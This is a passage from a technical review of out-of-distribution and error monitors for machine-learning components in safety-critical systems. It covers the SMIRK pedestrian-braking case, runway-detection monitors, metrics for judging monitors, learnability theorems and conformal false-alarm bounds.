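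The full system braked for the worker in all eight tests. He appeared in four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios, and the team ran each scenario twice, the second time with small random changes. Even if the detector cancelled braking in one encounter in twelve, eight independent runs would all succeed about half the time.

### Evidence from five shapes

The evidence that the detector rejects unfamiliar objects comes from a sphere, a cube, a cone, a pyramid and a cylinder. The team had already used the cylinder to train YOLOv5, as an example of an object that is not a person, and to tune the detector, as the unfamiliar object in the validation set. That leaves four shapes for testing, all plain and geometric like the cylinder.

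The verification data tested the detector on even less variety. The detector runs only on objects that YOLOv5 has taken for people, and pyramids are the only shape that Borg and colleagues report it mistaking for people in this data. If the 1,000 pictures divide evenly between cubes and pyramids, YOLOv5 produced about 456 false positives on 500 pictures of pyramids. The detector removed all of them, but the pictures come from only 20 simulated crossings. Even if those crossings were independent random trials, 20 successes would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 14% for pyramids, at 95% confidence, and would set no limit on the miss rate for dogs or plastic bags.

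At close range the detector failed on the cylinder because the reconstruction errors for cylinders and pedestrians overlapped. The team attributes the overlap to a shortage of close-up training pictures. They compared cut-offs of 10, 20 and 30 metres, below which the detector would ignore objects. A longer cut-off made the detector more accurate but left more of the road unchecked. They chose 10 metres, so SMIRK runs no out-of-distribution check on anything closer. At normal speeds the system usually assesses an object well before that point, but an object that suddenly appears within 10 metres of the car is not checked.

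A general result also casts doubt on this kind of detector. Bouman and Heskes (2025) proved in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that a simple autoencoder can copy an input perfectly however far it lies from the training data. A linear autoencoder keeps a few directions in the data, the columns of a matrix V, and copies an input x as x V Vᵀ. Any input made up only of those directions has the form a = c Vᵀ, where c is a row vector of coefficients. Because VᵀV is the identity matrix, the copy is c Vᵀ V Vᵀ = c Vᵀ = a, and the error is zero no matter how large c is.

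More complex networks can fail in a similar way. Bouman and Heskes trained one on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, then constructed an image that resembled none of them. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. Whether such failures occurred depended on the random starting values and sometimes changed from one round of training to the next, so a developer who has only normal data cannot tell in advance whether a particular autoencoder will fail. Bouman and Heskes recommend at least searching for such inputs before relying on the detector, but the SMIRK paper does not report a search.

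Autoencoders can also reject inputs they should accept. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a network with too little capacity may keep the features that all familiar groups share but lose those specific to one group, so that members of that group get high errors. The detector also rejected the construction worker, though probably for the simpler reason that the network had never trained on him. Raising the threshold would let more workers through, but it might also let through objects that the detector now rejects.

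### From the simulator to a road

Inside the simulator, the case gives good evidence that SMIRK brakes for the figures it was tested on and ignores the shapes. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios. Two still ended in collisions because the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the moving car. It never braked for a shape in the 13 scenarios written to test this or in their randomised repeats. Borg and colleagues conclude that the evidence is sufficient for the learned component within its operational design domain. The inconsistent limit on repeated misses and the results for the worker weaken that conclusion even there.

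They make no such claim for real traffic, and RISE's *SMIRK* project page forbids any use in a real vehicle. The safety case covers only the machine-learning part and assumes the rest of the car's development meets ISO 26262, the main safety standard for automotive electronics. It also leaves out deliberate attacks, because they are outside the scope of the standard the team followed for hazards of intended functions.

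Borg and colleagues' main reservation about the data is the limited range of negative examples, meaning objects that are not pedestrians. Apart from moving clouds, nothing appears in the simulator unless somebody scripts it, so the model and the detector encountered very few of the objects found on a real road. The radar is also simplified, with one signature for all pedestrians and another for all shapes. The team had earlier found that similar scenarios could give considerably different results in two simulators, so the figures may not hold even in another simulator.

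A version for real roads would need a new test of the detector on objects that radar and YOLOv5 actually confuse with people, and an estimate of how often cars encounter them. It would also need training pictures of every kind of person the operational design domain includes, in the clothes they wear. The 2021 roadmap proposed adding real photographs, weather, curves and several pedestrians in the next version. Having several pedestrians would make it harder to apply the rule that a rejected object stays rejected, because the team assumed only one object per scene when it adopted the rule.

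The developers would also have to test how drivers respond. The hazard analysis treats a missed pedestrian as controllable because the driver can brake, and the system relies on the same driver whenever the detector rejects a picture. At 70 kilometres an hour, a car four seconds from a collision is 78 metres away. The simulations included no human drivers, so they don't show how often a driver who expected the car to brake would react in time.

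## Unfamiliar inputs and inputs the model gets wrong

An input can be unlike the training data without causing an error, as SMIRK's construction worker showed, and only errors add to the hazard.

### Model scope

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs x on which its answer equals the true answer, Ω(x):

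D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

They use the term "out-of-model-scope detection" for the task of rejecting everything outside this set. The scope is specific to one model. If developers retrain the network, some inputs will enter the scope and others will leave it, even though the training data and the operational design domain (ODD) stay the same.

Guérin and colleagues brightened pictures from CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, to show how scope and familiarity differ. Their network labelled 93.7% of the original test pictures correctly, 80.4% at double brightness and 37.9% at four times the original brightness. It still correctly labels one picture of a cat that is badly washed out at the highest setting, but it mislabels an unaltered picture of a frog. A perfect OOD detector would reject the cat picture because it is unfamiliar and accept the frog picture because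 it is familiar, even though the network labels only the cat correctly.

An input can be outside the ODD even if it is familiar and the model gets it right. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, studied a model that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. Their ODD includes a cone of permitted approaches, which reaches from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles before the runway and 4 degrees to either side. A picture taken 4 nautical miles out is outside the ODD even if the model finds the runway in it. Only 64% of the 12,212 training images in the public collection they used came from inside the cone, so such a picture could also be familiar to a model trained on the whole collection. Dario and colleagues removed the images from outside the cone before training their model.

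It is hard to say where the training distribution ends. A familiar picture doesn't become unfamiliar at any particular brightness, and Guérin and colleagues cite earlier work in which even ordinary test images almost never lie between training images in the mathematical sense. Model scope is sharply defined, but checking whether an input belongs to it requires the true answer, which a running system doesn't have, so real monitors can only estimate the scope. If a monitor could always tell whether a yes-or-no classifier was right, reversing the answers it rejected would produce a perfect classifier.

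### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues tested how well OOD detection substitutes for error detection. They took three image collections as familiar data and paired each with nine unfamiliar sets: three with new classes, three with altered images (brightened, blurred or pixelated) and three with images altered by an attacker. They tested each of the 27 pairings with two network architectures, which gave 54 scenarios. Because they knew which set each image came from, they could simulate a detector that always told familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They measured its recall, the share of the model's errors that it rejected.

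For new classes the median recall was below 0.93, so in most of those scenarios the perfect detector let through more than 7% of the model's errors, all of them on familiar images. Recall was lower still for altered and attacked images. The model gets some of those right, so errors on familiar images make up a larger share of the total, and many of the detector's rejections discarded correct answers.

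These figures depend on how many unfamiliar inputs the test contains. The CIFAR10 network misclassifies 6.3% of familiar pictures and every picture from a new class. If half the inputs come from new classes, a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of the errors. If only 1 in 100 comes from a new class, it catches 14%, because most of the errors are on familiar pictures.

The argument for trusting a monitored model can still hold despite this result, because ordinary testing is meant to cover errors inside the envelope. In the worked example, accepted errors inside the envelope add 99 per million inputs to the hazard, and the target is 500, so a perfect detector would be enough to meet it. It would not be enough for a model that made dangerous errors on 6% of familiar inputs.

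The choice of goal also changed which monitor looked best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors in pairs across the 54 scenarios, once by how well they separated familiar from unfamiliar images and once by how well they caught errors. One of the six, Outside-the-Box, draws the smallest boxes that contain the training data in feature space and rejects anything outside them. It clearly had the highest recall for errors, but not for unfamiliar images. A developer who relied on published OOD scores could therefore pick the wrong monitor. For the other five, the comparison used the threshold that best balanced recall and precision on the test itself, so they would probably do worse in deployment.

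In the same experiments, one of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and those images tended to be outliers that stretched the boxes. When Guérin and colleagues fitted a simple version of Outside-the-Box only to correctly classified training images, its average recall of errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77 with almost no loss of precision.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

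A monitor that rejects everything catches every error, so a count of caught errors means little without a count of the correct answers lost. A companion paper by Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposes three measures. When each input stands alone and every error is equally dangerous, they reduce to shares of all inputs:

- Safety gain is the share on which the model errs and the monitor rejects.
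- Residual hazard is the share on which the model errs and the monitor accepts.
- Availability cost is the share on which the model is right and the monitor rejects.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the error rate of the model without a monitor. Residual hazard matches the first two terms of the hazard sum, the accepted errors inside and outside the envelope. This simple version leaves out the third term, failures of the fallback.

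In their general form, the measures compare what happens to the whole system with and without the monitor, and the results can differ greatly from those based on detection errors alone. The companion paper describes 53 runs in which a simulated car had to brake for a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars, with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and sensor faults. Judged by the detection errors it caught, the monitor did well, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. But 15% of the runs ended in an accident without the monitor, and it prevented only half of these. It also cut the car's driving time by 80%, because each run ended as soon as the monitor stopped the car, even if the alarm was false.

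In another of the paper's simulations, a drone has to choose an emergency landing spot. Wrongly rejecting a spot can be dangerous, because the drone opens a parachute wherever it is if the monitor rejects every candidate. The monitor's safety gain was 0.805 when the test counted the unsafe candidates it rejected, but 0.108 when the test compared the safety of the spots where the drone would have landed.

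### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario and colleagues applied the three measures to their runway model, a small version of the YOLOv5 network that SMIRK uses. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the model missed the runway or drew any false box. For a box to count as correctly placed, they required an overlap of 0.7 rather than the usual 0.5. By these criteria, the model erred on 20.2% of the test images.

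They then added three monitors in sequence:

- The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the landing cone. In a real aircraft these would come from GPS and motion sensors.
- The OOD monitor measures the brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges in each image. It rejects the image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training data.
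- The out-of-model-scope monitor reads values from the network's last layer before the output and rejects an image if they fall outside boxes fitted to correct detections.

The last column of the table follows from the others. It gives the share of rejected images on which the model was wrong.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
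| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 21% |
| ODD and out-of-model-scope | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% |
| OOD and out-of-model-scope | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 26% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

Together the monitors cut the hazard from 0.202 to 0.105, but they also rejected images the model got right, which made up 31.1% of all images. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, since the combined gain is close to the sum of the separate ones. They also conclude that the system is not available often enough for safety-critical use.

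The three monitors reduced the hazard by 0.097, but they rejected 41% of the images to do so. Rejecting the same number at random would have reduced it by about 0.082. The model still erred on 18% of the images the monitors accepted, compared with 20% with no monitor, so a pilot who trusted the model whenever the monitors accepted an image would have gained very little.

Most of the selectivity came from the out-of-model-scope monitor. The model was wrong on 38% of the images that monitor rejected, almost twice its overall error rate. The ODD monitor's rejections were nearly unrelated to the model's errors, because the model did nearly as well outside the landing cone as inside it. The ODD monitor is meant to enforce the limits of the safety claim, so this is not a fault. The availability cost counts every correct answer outside the cone as a loss, although the developers never intended the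 system to work there.

The result was very different on damaged images. Dario and colleagues applied five kinds of corruption at three strengths to the same test images and ran the OOD and out-of-model-scope monitors on each version. They didn't run the ODD monitor because the aircraft's recorded position doesn't change when its camera fails. Four of the fifteen conditions show the range of results.

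| Corruption | Hazard without monitor | OOD monitor: safety gain | OOD monitor: availability cost | Out-of-model-scope monitor: safety gain | Out-of-model-scope monitor: availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, strongest | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 0.085 |
| Brightness, strongest | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.395 | 0.204 | 0.098 |
| Fog, strongest | 0.293 | 0.281 | 0.666 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
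| Frosted blur, medium | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 0.108 |

Under the strongest noise, the model was wrong on 81.6% of the images, and the OOD monitor caught all of these errors by rejecting every image. That is sensible when the model is wrong so often. In the strongest fog, the monitor rejected 95% of the images, although the model was still right on 71% of them. Dario and colleagues accept rejecting images the model gets right because such conditions are rare. Medium frosted blur barely changed the four properties that the monitor measures, and the monitor missed most of the errors.

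The out-of-model-scope monitor was the most selective of the three on clean images. Under the strongest noise, the model got 81.6% of images wrong, and the errors the monitor caught made up only 4.7% of all images. It rejected 13% of images, and the model was right on most of those. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught more than twice as many errors. The monitor uses the model's own features, which the noise may have corrupted for both. Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first and using the out-of-model-scope monitor on the rest.

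The term "out-of-model-scope" has no agreed meaning yet. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an image in which a runway model detects too few of the features that matter to its task, such as runway edges. The paper's monitor checks 34 of 512 internal features and reached an AUROC of 0.96 on an artificial dataset. That score does not measure the share of the model's errors that the monitor catches, because a model can detect the right features and still misplace the runway.

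### Alarms that come too late

In a system that acts over time, a monitor must also raise the alarm early enough for a response to help. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, tested this on a simulated robot arm trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) to pick up a box and move it to a target. In familiar conditions, the arm succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts. They then made the box larger or heavier, replaced it with a sphere, placed it near the edge of the table or set it moving, and ran 100 attempts with each change.

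Three detectors monitored the arm. One compared each state of the arm and box with the nearest states seen in training. The other two predicted what would happen next and measured the prediction error. All three did well by the usual standard, with an average AUROC of about 0.9 for distinguishing disturbed attempts from normal ones.

Haider and colleagues then asked whether the alarms could have prevented accidents. They counted an event as critical if the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 centimetres. To find the latest moment at which an alarm would have helped, they replayed the attempt for each critical event, freezing the arm earlier and earlier until the box no longer fell. With thresholds set on normal data, the detectors raised the alarm in time for an average of 52% to 65% of critical events. They also raised it in 81% to 85% of the disturbed attempts in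 which nothing critical happened.

The two kinds of score differed widely for the moving box. The detectors recognised this disturbance with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.98 but gave timely warning of only 18% to 32% of the critical events. The fallback was partly responsible, because freezing the arm could have prevented only 27 of the 68 critical events, however early the alarm came.

The arm delivered the heavy box, an unfamiliar condition, in 82 of 100 attempts. But 30 attempts included a critical drop, so at least 12 of the successful ones did too. Developers have to decide what counts as an error before they can say what lies within a model's scope, and for a safety case, task completion may be the wrong test.

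Eilers, Burton and colleagues describe another source of false alarms, specific to systems that choose actions, in *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*. A common detector trains several copies of the agent and treats disagreement between them as a sign of unfamiliarity. If an obstacle can be passed safely on either side, some copies will go left and others right, and the detector will flag the situation even though it is familiar to all of them. Eilers and colleagues therefore compare the disagreement with the level found in the most similar familiar situation, and count only the excess as a sign of unfamiliarity.

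### Whether detectors recognise unfamiliar inputs

Guérin and colleagues object that familiarity is the wrong thing to measure. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that most detectors do not measure familiarity either. They rely on a classifier trained only to tell its own classes apart, and that training does not require it to learn what distinguishes those classes from everything else. In one test, a network trained to separate aeroplanes, cats and trucks produced features for dogs that almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance between features scored an AUROC of 0.537 on dogs, close to chance.

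Larger networks have the same problem to a lesser degree. The paper estimates the best score that any feature-based detector could reach. Its estimate comes from a simple classifier trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. Even with the largest network, trained on images from across the internet, this score fell more than 5% short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult set of new classes. Real detectors did worse still, because the features that matter cannot be known in advance. Choosing the best features for one unfamiliar collection made detection worse on others.

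Detectors based on confidence do not distinguish uncertainty about an input's label from uncertainty about whether the input is familiar. A classifier gives a low-confidence label to a photograph that contains both a desk and a chair, even though the photograph is familiar. It may give a high-confidence label to a striped texture from outside the training classes. Across 14 models, confidence-based detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

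Modelling the training data directly does not remove the difficulty. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is unfamiliar depends on the ratio p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar), and we can estimate only the denominator from training data. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar inputs come from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values −2 and 2 are equally improbable under the familiar curve, so a perfect model of the training data gives them the same score, but 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. Scoring by improbability gives an AUROC of about 86%, whereas treating larger numbers as more unfamiliar gives 92%. Choosing the better rule requires knowing on which side the unfamiliar inputs will fall.

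The paper tests several remedies and finds limits to each. Training a classifier to be unsure about a collection of outside images improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. Adding an "anything else" class worked only when its training examples resembled the unfamiliar inputs that came later. A network trained with cups and skyscrapers in that class correctly put bottles and cans there too, but failed on hamsters and mice, which were closer to porcupines, one of its familiar classes.

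These objections count less against confidence when the goal is to catch errors. A classifier that gives desk and chair similar probabilities is more likely to be wrong, so rejecting the photograph may be useful even though it is familiar. Shin and Kim (2026) report in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that feature-based OOD detectors consistently predict a classifier's errors less well than its top probability does. They predicted errors better by combining that probability with a measure of how far an image's features lie from those of correctly classified training images with the same predicted label. Across five networks, the combination matched or beat confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests under changed conditions, though the gains were small where confidence already worked well.

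### Inputs that nobody has labelled

Guérin and colleagues recommend that researchers judge monitors by the errors they catch, and note that this is easy because test collections come with labels. Their monitors need no examples of errors for training, but measuring how many errors a monitor catches requires the true answer for every test input, which makes it much harder after deployment. When a car enters a country with new road signs, nobody has labelled pictures of them yet, but a novelty detector can flag them on the first day so that engineers can collect and label them. Hodge and colleagues describe OOD detection as a trigger for retraining the model and the detector, and for revising the safety case and the ODD.

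One can also argue for rejecting unfamiliar inputs that the model would have got right. A safety case needs evidence that the model works in each kind of situation, and a correct answer in an untested one may be luck. On this view, the washed-out cat belongs outside the envelope until someone has tested the model on washed-out pictures. Rejecting such inputs reduces availability, and the runway study shows that the loss can be large.

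A developer can also check both whether an input is unfamiliar and whether the model is likely to get it wrong. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) give each input one score for familiarity and another for the likelihood that its label is correct, and accept the input only if each score passes its own threshold. On a standard set of benchmarks, this produced more reliable classifiers than a single score did. Some of the advantage is built into one of their measures, which uses the test data to choose the best pair of thresholds, so two scores can never do worse on it than the best single score. The familiarity score helped considerably with inputs very unlike the training data but added little for new classes that resembled the old ones.

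## What can be proved about detecting the unforeseen

Tests cannot measure how often a detector misses kinds of input that nobody has collected. That would take a proof that a detector built from enough familiar data rejects unfamiliar inputs of any kind at a known rate. Theorists have shown that no such guarantee exists in general, but they have found assumptions that make one possible. They have also proved bounds on other quantities, such as the false alarm rate, that require no unfamiliar data.

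### A definition of success

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats detection as a learning problem. The algorithm receives only n labelled examples from the familiar distribution. In use, a share α of the inputs comes from an unfamiliar distribution, and the developer knows neither α nor that distribution. The algorithm must output a rule h that labels familiar inputs correctly and puts all unfamiliar ones in an extra class.

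The risk of a rule is its average loss per input:

R_α(h) = (1 − α) · R_in(h) + α · R_out(h)

If the rule only has to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, and each mistake has a loss of 1, then R_in is the false alarm rate and R_out is the miss rate. A domain is a familiar distribution paired with an unfamiliar one. Detection is learnable over a set of domains if some algorithm's expected risk approaches the lowest risk any available rule can achieve, at a rate that holds for every domain in the set. Using a larger set means assuming less about what may turn up.

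Fang and colleagues found a condition that every learnable problem of this kind must meet, for every value of α:

lowest R_α = (1 − α) · lowest R_in + α · lowest R_out

A single rule must come as close as possible to both the lowest false alarm rate and the lowest miss rate, because the training data contain no information about α. The algorithm therefore outputs the same rule whether α is 0.001 or 0.9, and that rule can be close to the best for every α only if it is close to the best on both kinds of input.

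### When familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap

The condition fails if some inputs could come from either distribution. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers spread evenly from 0 to 10, and unfamiliar ones are spread evenly from 8 to 18. A rule that accepts everything raises no false alarms, and a rule that rejects everything misses no unfamiliar inputs, so both terms on the right-hand side are zero. But every rule must either accept or reject each number between 8 and 10. Accepting them all misses 20% of the unfamiliar inputs, and rejecting them all raises false alarms on 20% of the familiar ones. If α is 0.01, accepting them adds 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 to the risk and rejecting them adds 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198. The lowest possible risk is 0.002, so the two sides of the equation differ. If α is 0.9, accepting adds 0.18 and rejecting adds 0.02, so rejecting is better.

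Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is not learnable over the set of all domains, unless the available rules all divide familiar from unfamiliar inputs in the same way. They prove a similar result for AUROC. They also suggest that near-OOD detection may be unlearnable because inputs that resemble the training data may overlap with it.

*GradPCA* (2025) proves that for any finished detector, there is some unfamiliar distribution on which the detector does no better than random guessing. Suppose a detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs. If it also accepts 95% of inputs from an unfamiliar distribution, a rejection is no evidence that an input is unfamiliar. The theorem rules out guaranteeing a better-than-chance miss rate on every unfamiliar distribution, but it does not show that a car will ever encounter one on which the detector does this badly.

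### When they do not overlap

Fang and colleagues show that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unforeseen inputs never overlap, as with German and French road signs, which never look exactly alike. For the ordinary neural networks they study, detection over all non-overlapping domains is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. That exception is of little use for pictures, because the number of possible 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures, though finite, has about 7,400 digits, and a training set covers almost none of them.

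Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, allow any detection rule and relax the definition of learning. Under uniform learnability, the developer can calculate in advance how many examples will give the required accuracy and confidence, whatever the domain. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm draws examples until it reaches that accuracy and confidence, so the number depends on the unknown distribution and the developer can't know it in advance. A safety case could use either guarantee.

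Even non-uniform learning fails if the only assumption is that the distributions do not overlap. The proof compares two domains that the algorithm can hardly tell apart:

1. In the plain domain, familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the algorithm stops after M examples.
2. The other domain has a tiny gap of width g that contains no familiar inputs. All unfamiliar inputs sit at one point y inside the gap.
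3. The chance that any of the M examples from the plain domain falls in the gap is at most M · g. For a small enough gap, the algorithm almost always outputs the same rule in both domains.
4. If the algorithm accepts y with probability q, its risk in the domain with the gap is at least about α · q.
5. The gap could be anywhere, so the same limit applies at every point. In the plain domain, false alarms therefore contribute about (1 − α)(1 − q).
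6. The larger of these two risks is smallest when q = 1 − α, and both then equal α(1 − α).

No algorithm can guarantee an expected risk below α(1 − α) over all non-overlapping domains, where α is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, this floor is 0.0099, only 1% lower than the risk of 0.01 from using no detector and accepting every input.

Garov and Chaudhuri also prove a "no free lunch" theorem, named after a classic result on ordinary learning. Suppose the developer collects N examples, and the set of domains is so rich that, among some 3N points, any 2N could be familiar and the other N unfamiliar. The examples cover at most N of the familiar points, so at least N remain unseen, and nothing distinguishes them from the unfamiliar ones. Accepting all unseen points misses every unfamiliar input, at a risk of α, while rejecting them turns away at least half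 of the familiar inputs, at a risk of at least (1 − α)/2. No algorithm can guarantee a risk below the smaller of α and (1 − α)/2. When fewer than a third of inputs are unfamiliar, the smaller is α, the risk of accepting everything. If the set of domains is this rich for every N, collecting more data does not help.

These are worst-case results. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data have favourable properties and because benchmarks test typical cases instead of the worst ones. This may well explain the good published scores, but a safety case can rely on it only a little, because nobody knows how the next unforeseen kind of input will arise, so nobody can say which cases are typical.

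### Assumptions that make learning possible

Garov and Chaudhuri work out which further assumptions are enough. The table gives their results for inputs described by two or more measurements.

| Assumption | Learnable if the algorithm may draw as many examples as it needs | Learnable with a number of examples fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs lie more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region also has a known maximum diameter |
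| No overlap, and the density of one of the distributions changes no faster than a known limit | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region also has a known maximum diameter |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex (it has no dents or holes) | No | No |
| No overlap, a convex familiar region, and a familiar distribution with a density | Yes | No |

If every unfamiliar input is known to lie more than a distance τ from every training example, an algorithm that accepts an input only when some training example lies within τ of it has a miss rate of zero. Its false alarms become rarer as training examples cover more of the familiar region.

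Filling the region can take an enormous number of examples. The proof divides the space into fewer than (2√d · R/τ)^d cells, where d is the number of measurements and R is the diameter of the familiar region, and requires an example in every cell that contains a significant share of familiar inputs. If R is ten times τ, this upper limit is 800 cells for two measurements and about 10^18 for ten. SMIRK's autoencoder describes each picture with 1,024 numbers. Data that vary in only a few directions would need far fewer examples, but a developer would have to show that the data vary this way.

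Fang and colleagues identify other cases in which detection is learnable. If only finitely many familiar distributions are possible and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when each familiar distribution has a rule that is nearly optimal both on it and on every unfamiliar distribution that could accompany it. Detection is also learnable if, among other conditions, one of the available rules is perfect and there is a limit on how densely unfamiliar inputs can cluster. They conclude that developers should not expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

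### Envelopes with a simple shape

A developer who knows what kind of shape the envelope has needs much less data. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies how to learn a region from examples that all lie inside it, and notes that OOD detection can be viewed this way. The basic method accepts only the inputs that lie in every region of the assumed shape that contains all the examples. The true envelope is one of these regions, so the method never accepts an input from outside it.

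Suppose the envelope is a box, meaning a fixed range for each of d measured variables, such as speed, altitude and temperature. The method then accepts the smallest box that contains the examples. It can still reject inputs near the edges of the true envelope, and a short calculation bounds how many:

- The box has 2d sides. Just inside each side, mark off a strip that contains a share ε/2d of the familiar inputs.
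- If at least one example falls in every strip, the smallest box leaves out at most a share ε of familiar inputs.
- The chance that all n examples miss at least one strip is at most 2d · (1 − ε/2d)^n.

For ten variables and a false alarm rate of at most 1%, about 12,000 examples bring this chance down to 5%.

A monitor that checks each variable against a fixed range has a miss rate of zero for departures from those ranges, including kinds that nobody has imagined. This guarantee holds only if the sensors read correctly and the operating envelope can be described by a separate range for each variable. Separate limits also miss new combinations of values that are each within range, which is why EASA asks for a check on the distribution. And a car can be inside every range when a strange object appears on the road. The guarantee therefore suits a monitor of the operational design domain (ODD)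 much better than a detector that works on images.

Some equally simple shapes do not allow a guarantee of this kind. The method works with a number of examples fixed in advance if the shapes formed by intersecting finitely many regions have a finite VC dimension, a measure of how flexibly a family of regions can separate points. Boxes meet this condition because intersecting them gives only more boxes, but half-planes do not, because intersecting them gives polygons with any number of sides. If the learned region must have exactly the assumed shape, the standard axioms of mathematics may not settle whether any method without random choices succeeds. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) proved this for one artificial family of regions in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*.

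### Bounds on false alarms

A developer can bound the false alarm rate for any detector, with no assumption about the shape of the envelope. The method, called a conformal test, compares the score of a new input with the scores of n calibration inputs, which are familiar inputs kept out of training. If high scores mean unfamiliar, the formula in *ConfHit* (2026) becomes:

p = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1)

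The detector rejects x if p ≤ β, where β is the false alarm rate that the developer will tolerate. The ten daytime pictures in the earlier invented example had distances of 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10, 11, 13, 16 and 22. A night picture with a distance of 25 is farther than all of them, so p = 1/11, or about 0.09, and the detector rejects it at β = 0.1. If a night picture has a distance of 19, one daytime picture is farther, so p = 2/11, or about 0.18, and the detector accepts it. With ten calibration pictures, p cannot be lower than 1/11. To reject anything at β = 0.05, the developer needs at least 19 calibration pictures.

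The bound assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration inputs and the new input is equally likely. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes this as symmetry, with no score having a special role. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Under exchangeability, a new familiar input is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has a 1/11 chance of scoring highest of eleven. If no scores are tied, the false alarm rate is also not much below β. The lower bound in *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) puts it between 9.1% and 10% here.

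These figures are averages over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) warns that the bound can fail consistently for a developer with an "unlucky" set, and constructs stricter p-values that hold with high probability for the set in hand. When the set is small, its false alarm rate can be far from the average. For example, a detector that rejects everything above the highest of ten calibration scores has a false alarm rate over 20% if all ten fall in the lowest 80% of scores for familiar inputs. This happens with probability 0.8^10, or to about one developer in nine.

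A bound on false alarms does not limit misses. A detector that assigns scores at random can still satisfy a 5% bound on false alarms while missing 95% of unfamiliar inputs. Unfamiliar inputs in the calibration set can also increase misses. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that this contamination often lowers the false alarm rate below its limit and makes the detector less able to catch outliers. If the night picture with a distance of 25 were in the calibration set, the detector would reject only one of the other four night pictures, the one with a distance of 30.

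The bound also fails if familiar inputs change after calibration. Suppose an ageing lens adds 10 to the distance of every daytime picture. The ten distances become 12, 14, 15, 17, 18, 20, 21, 23, 26 and 32, but the highest calibration score is still 22. Three of the ten distances now exceed it, so the false alarm rate is 30%, three times the limit.

A skewed calibration set has the same effect. *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) gives the example of a detector for adversarial prompts to a language model. If the developers choose the reference prompts according to who wrote them, ordinary prompts from other users may score differently, and the guarantee no longer holds. Weighting the calibration examples can correct this if the developers know how the calibration distribution differs from the one in use. If rain makes up 10% of the calibration scenes but 30% of the scenes in use, each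 rainy calibration scene gets a weight of 3 and each dry one a weight of 7/9. But weighting cannot correct for a kind of scene that is missing from the calibration set.

### Bounds on errors among accepted inputs

Selective classification lets a model abstain on some inputs. A developer can use it to bound the model's error rate on the inputs that the monitor accepts, which is closer to what the safety case needs than a false alarm rate.

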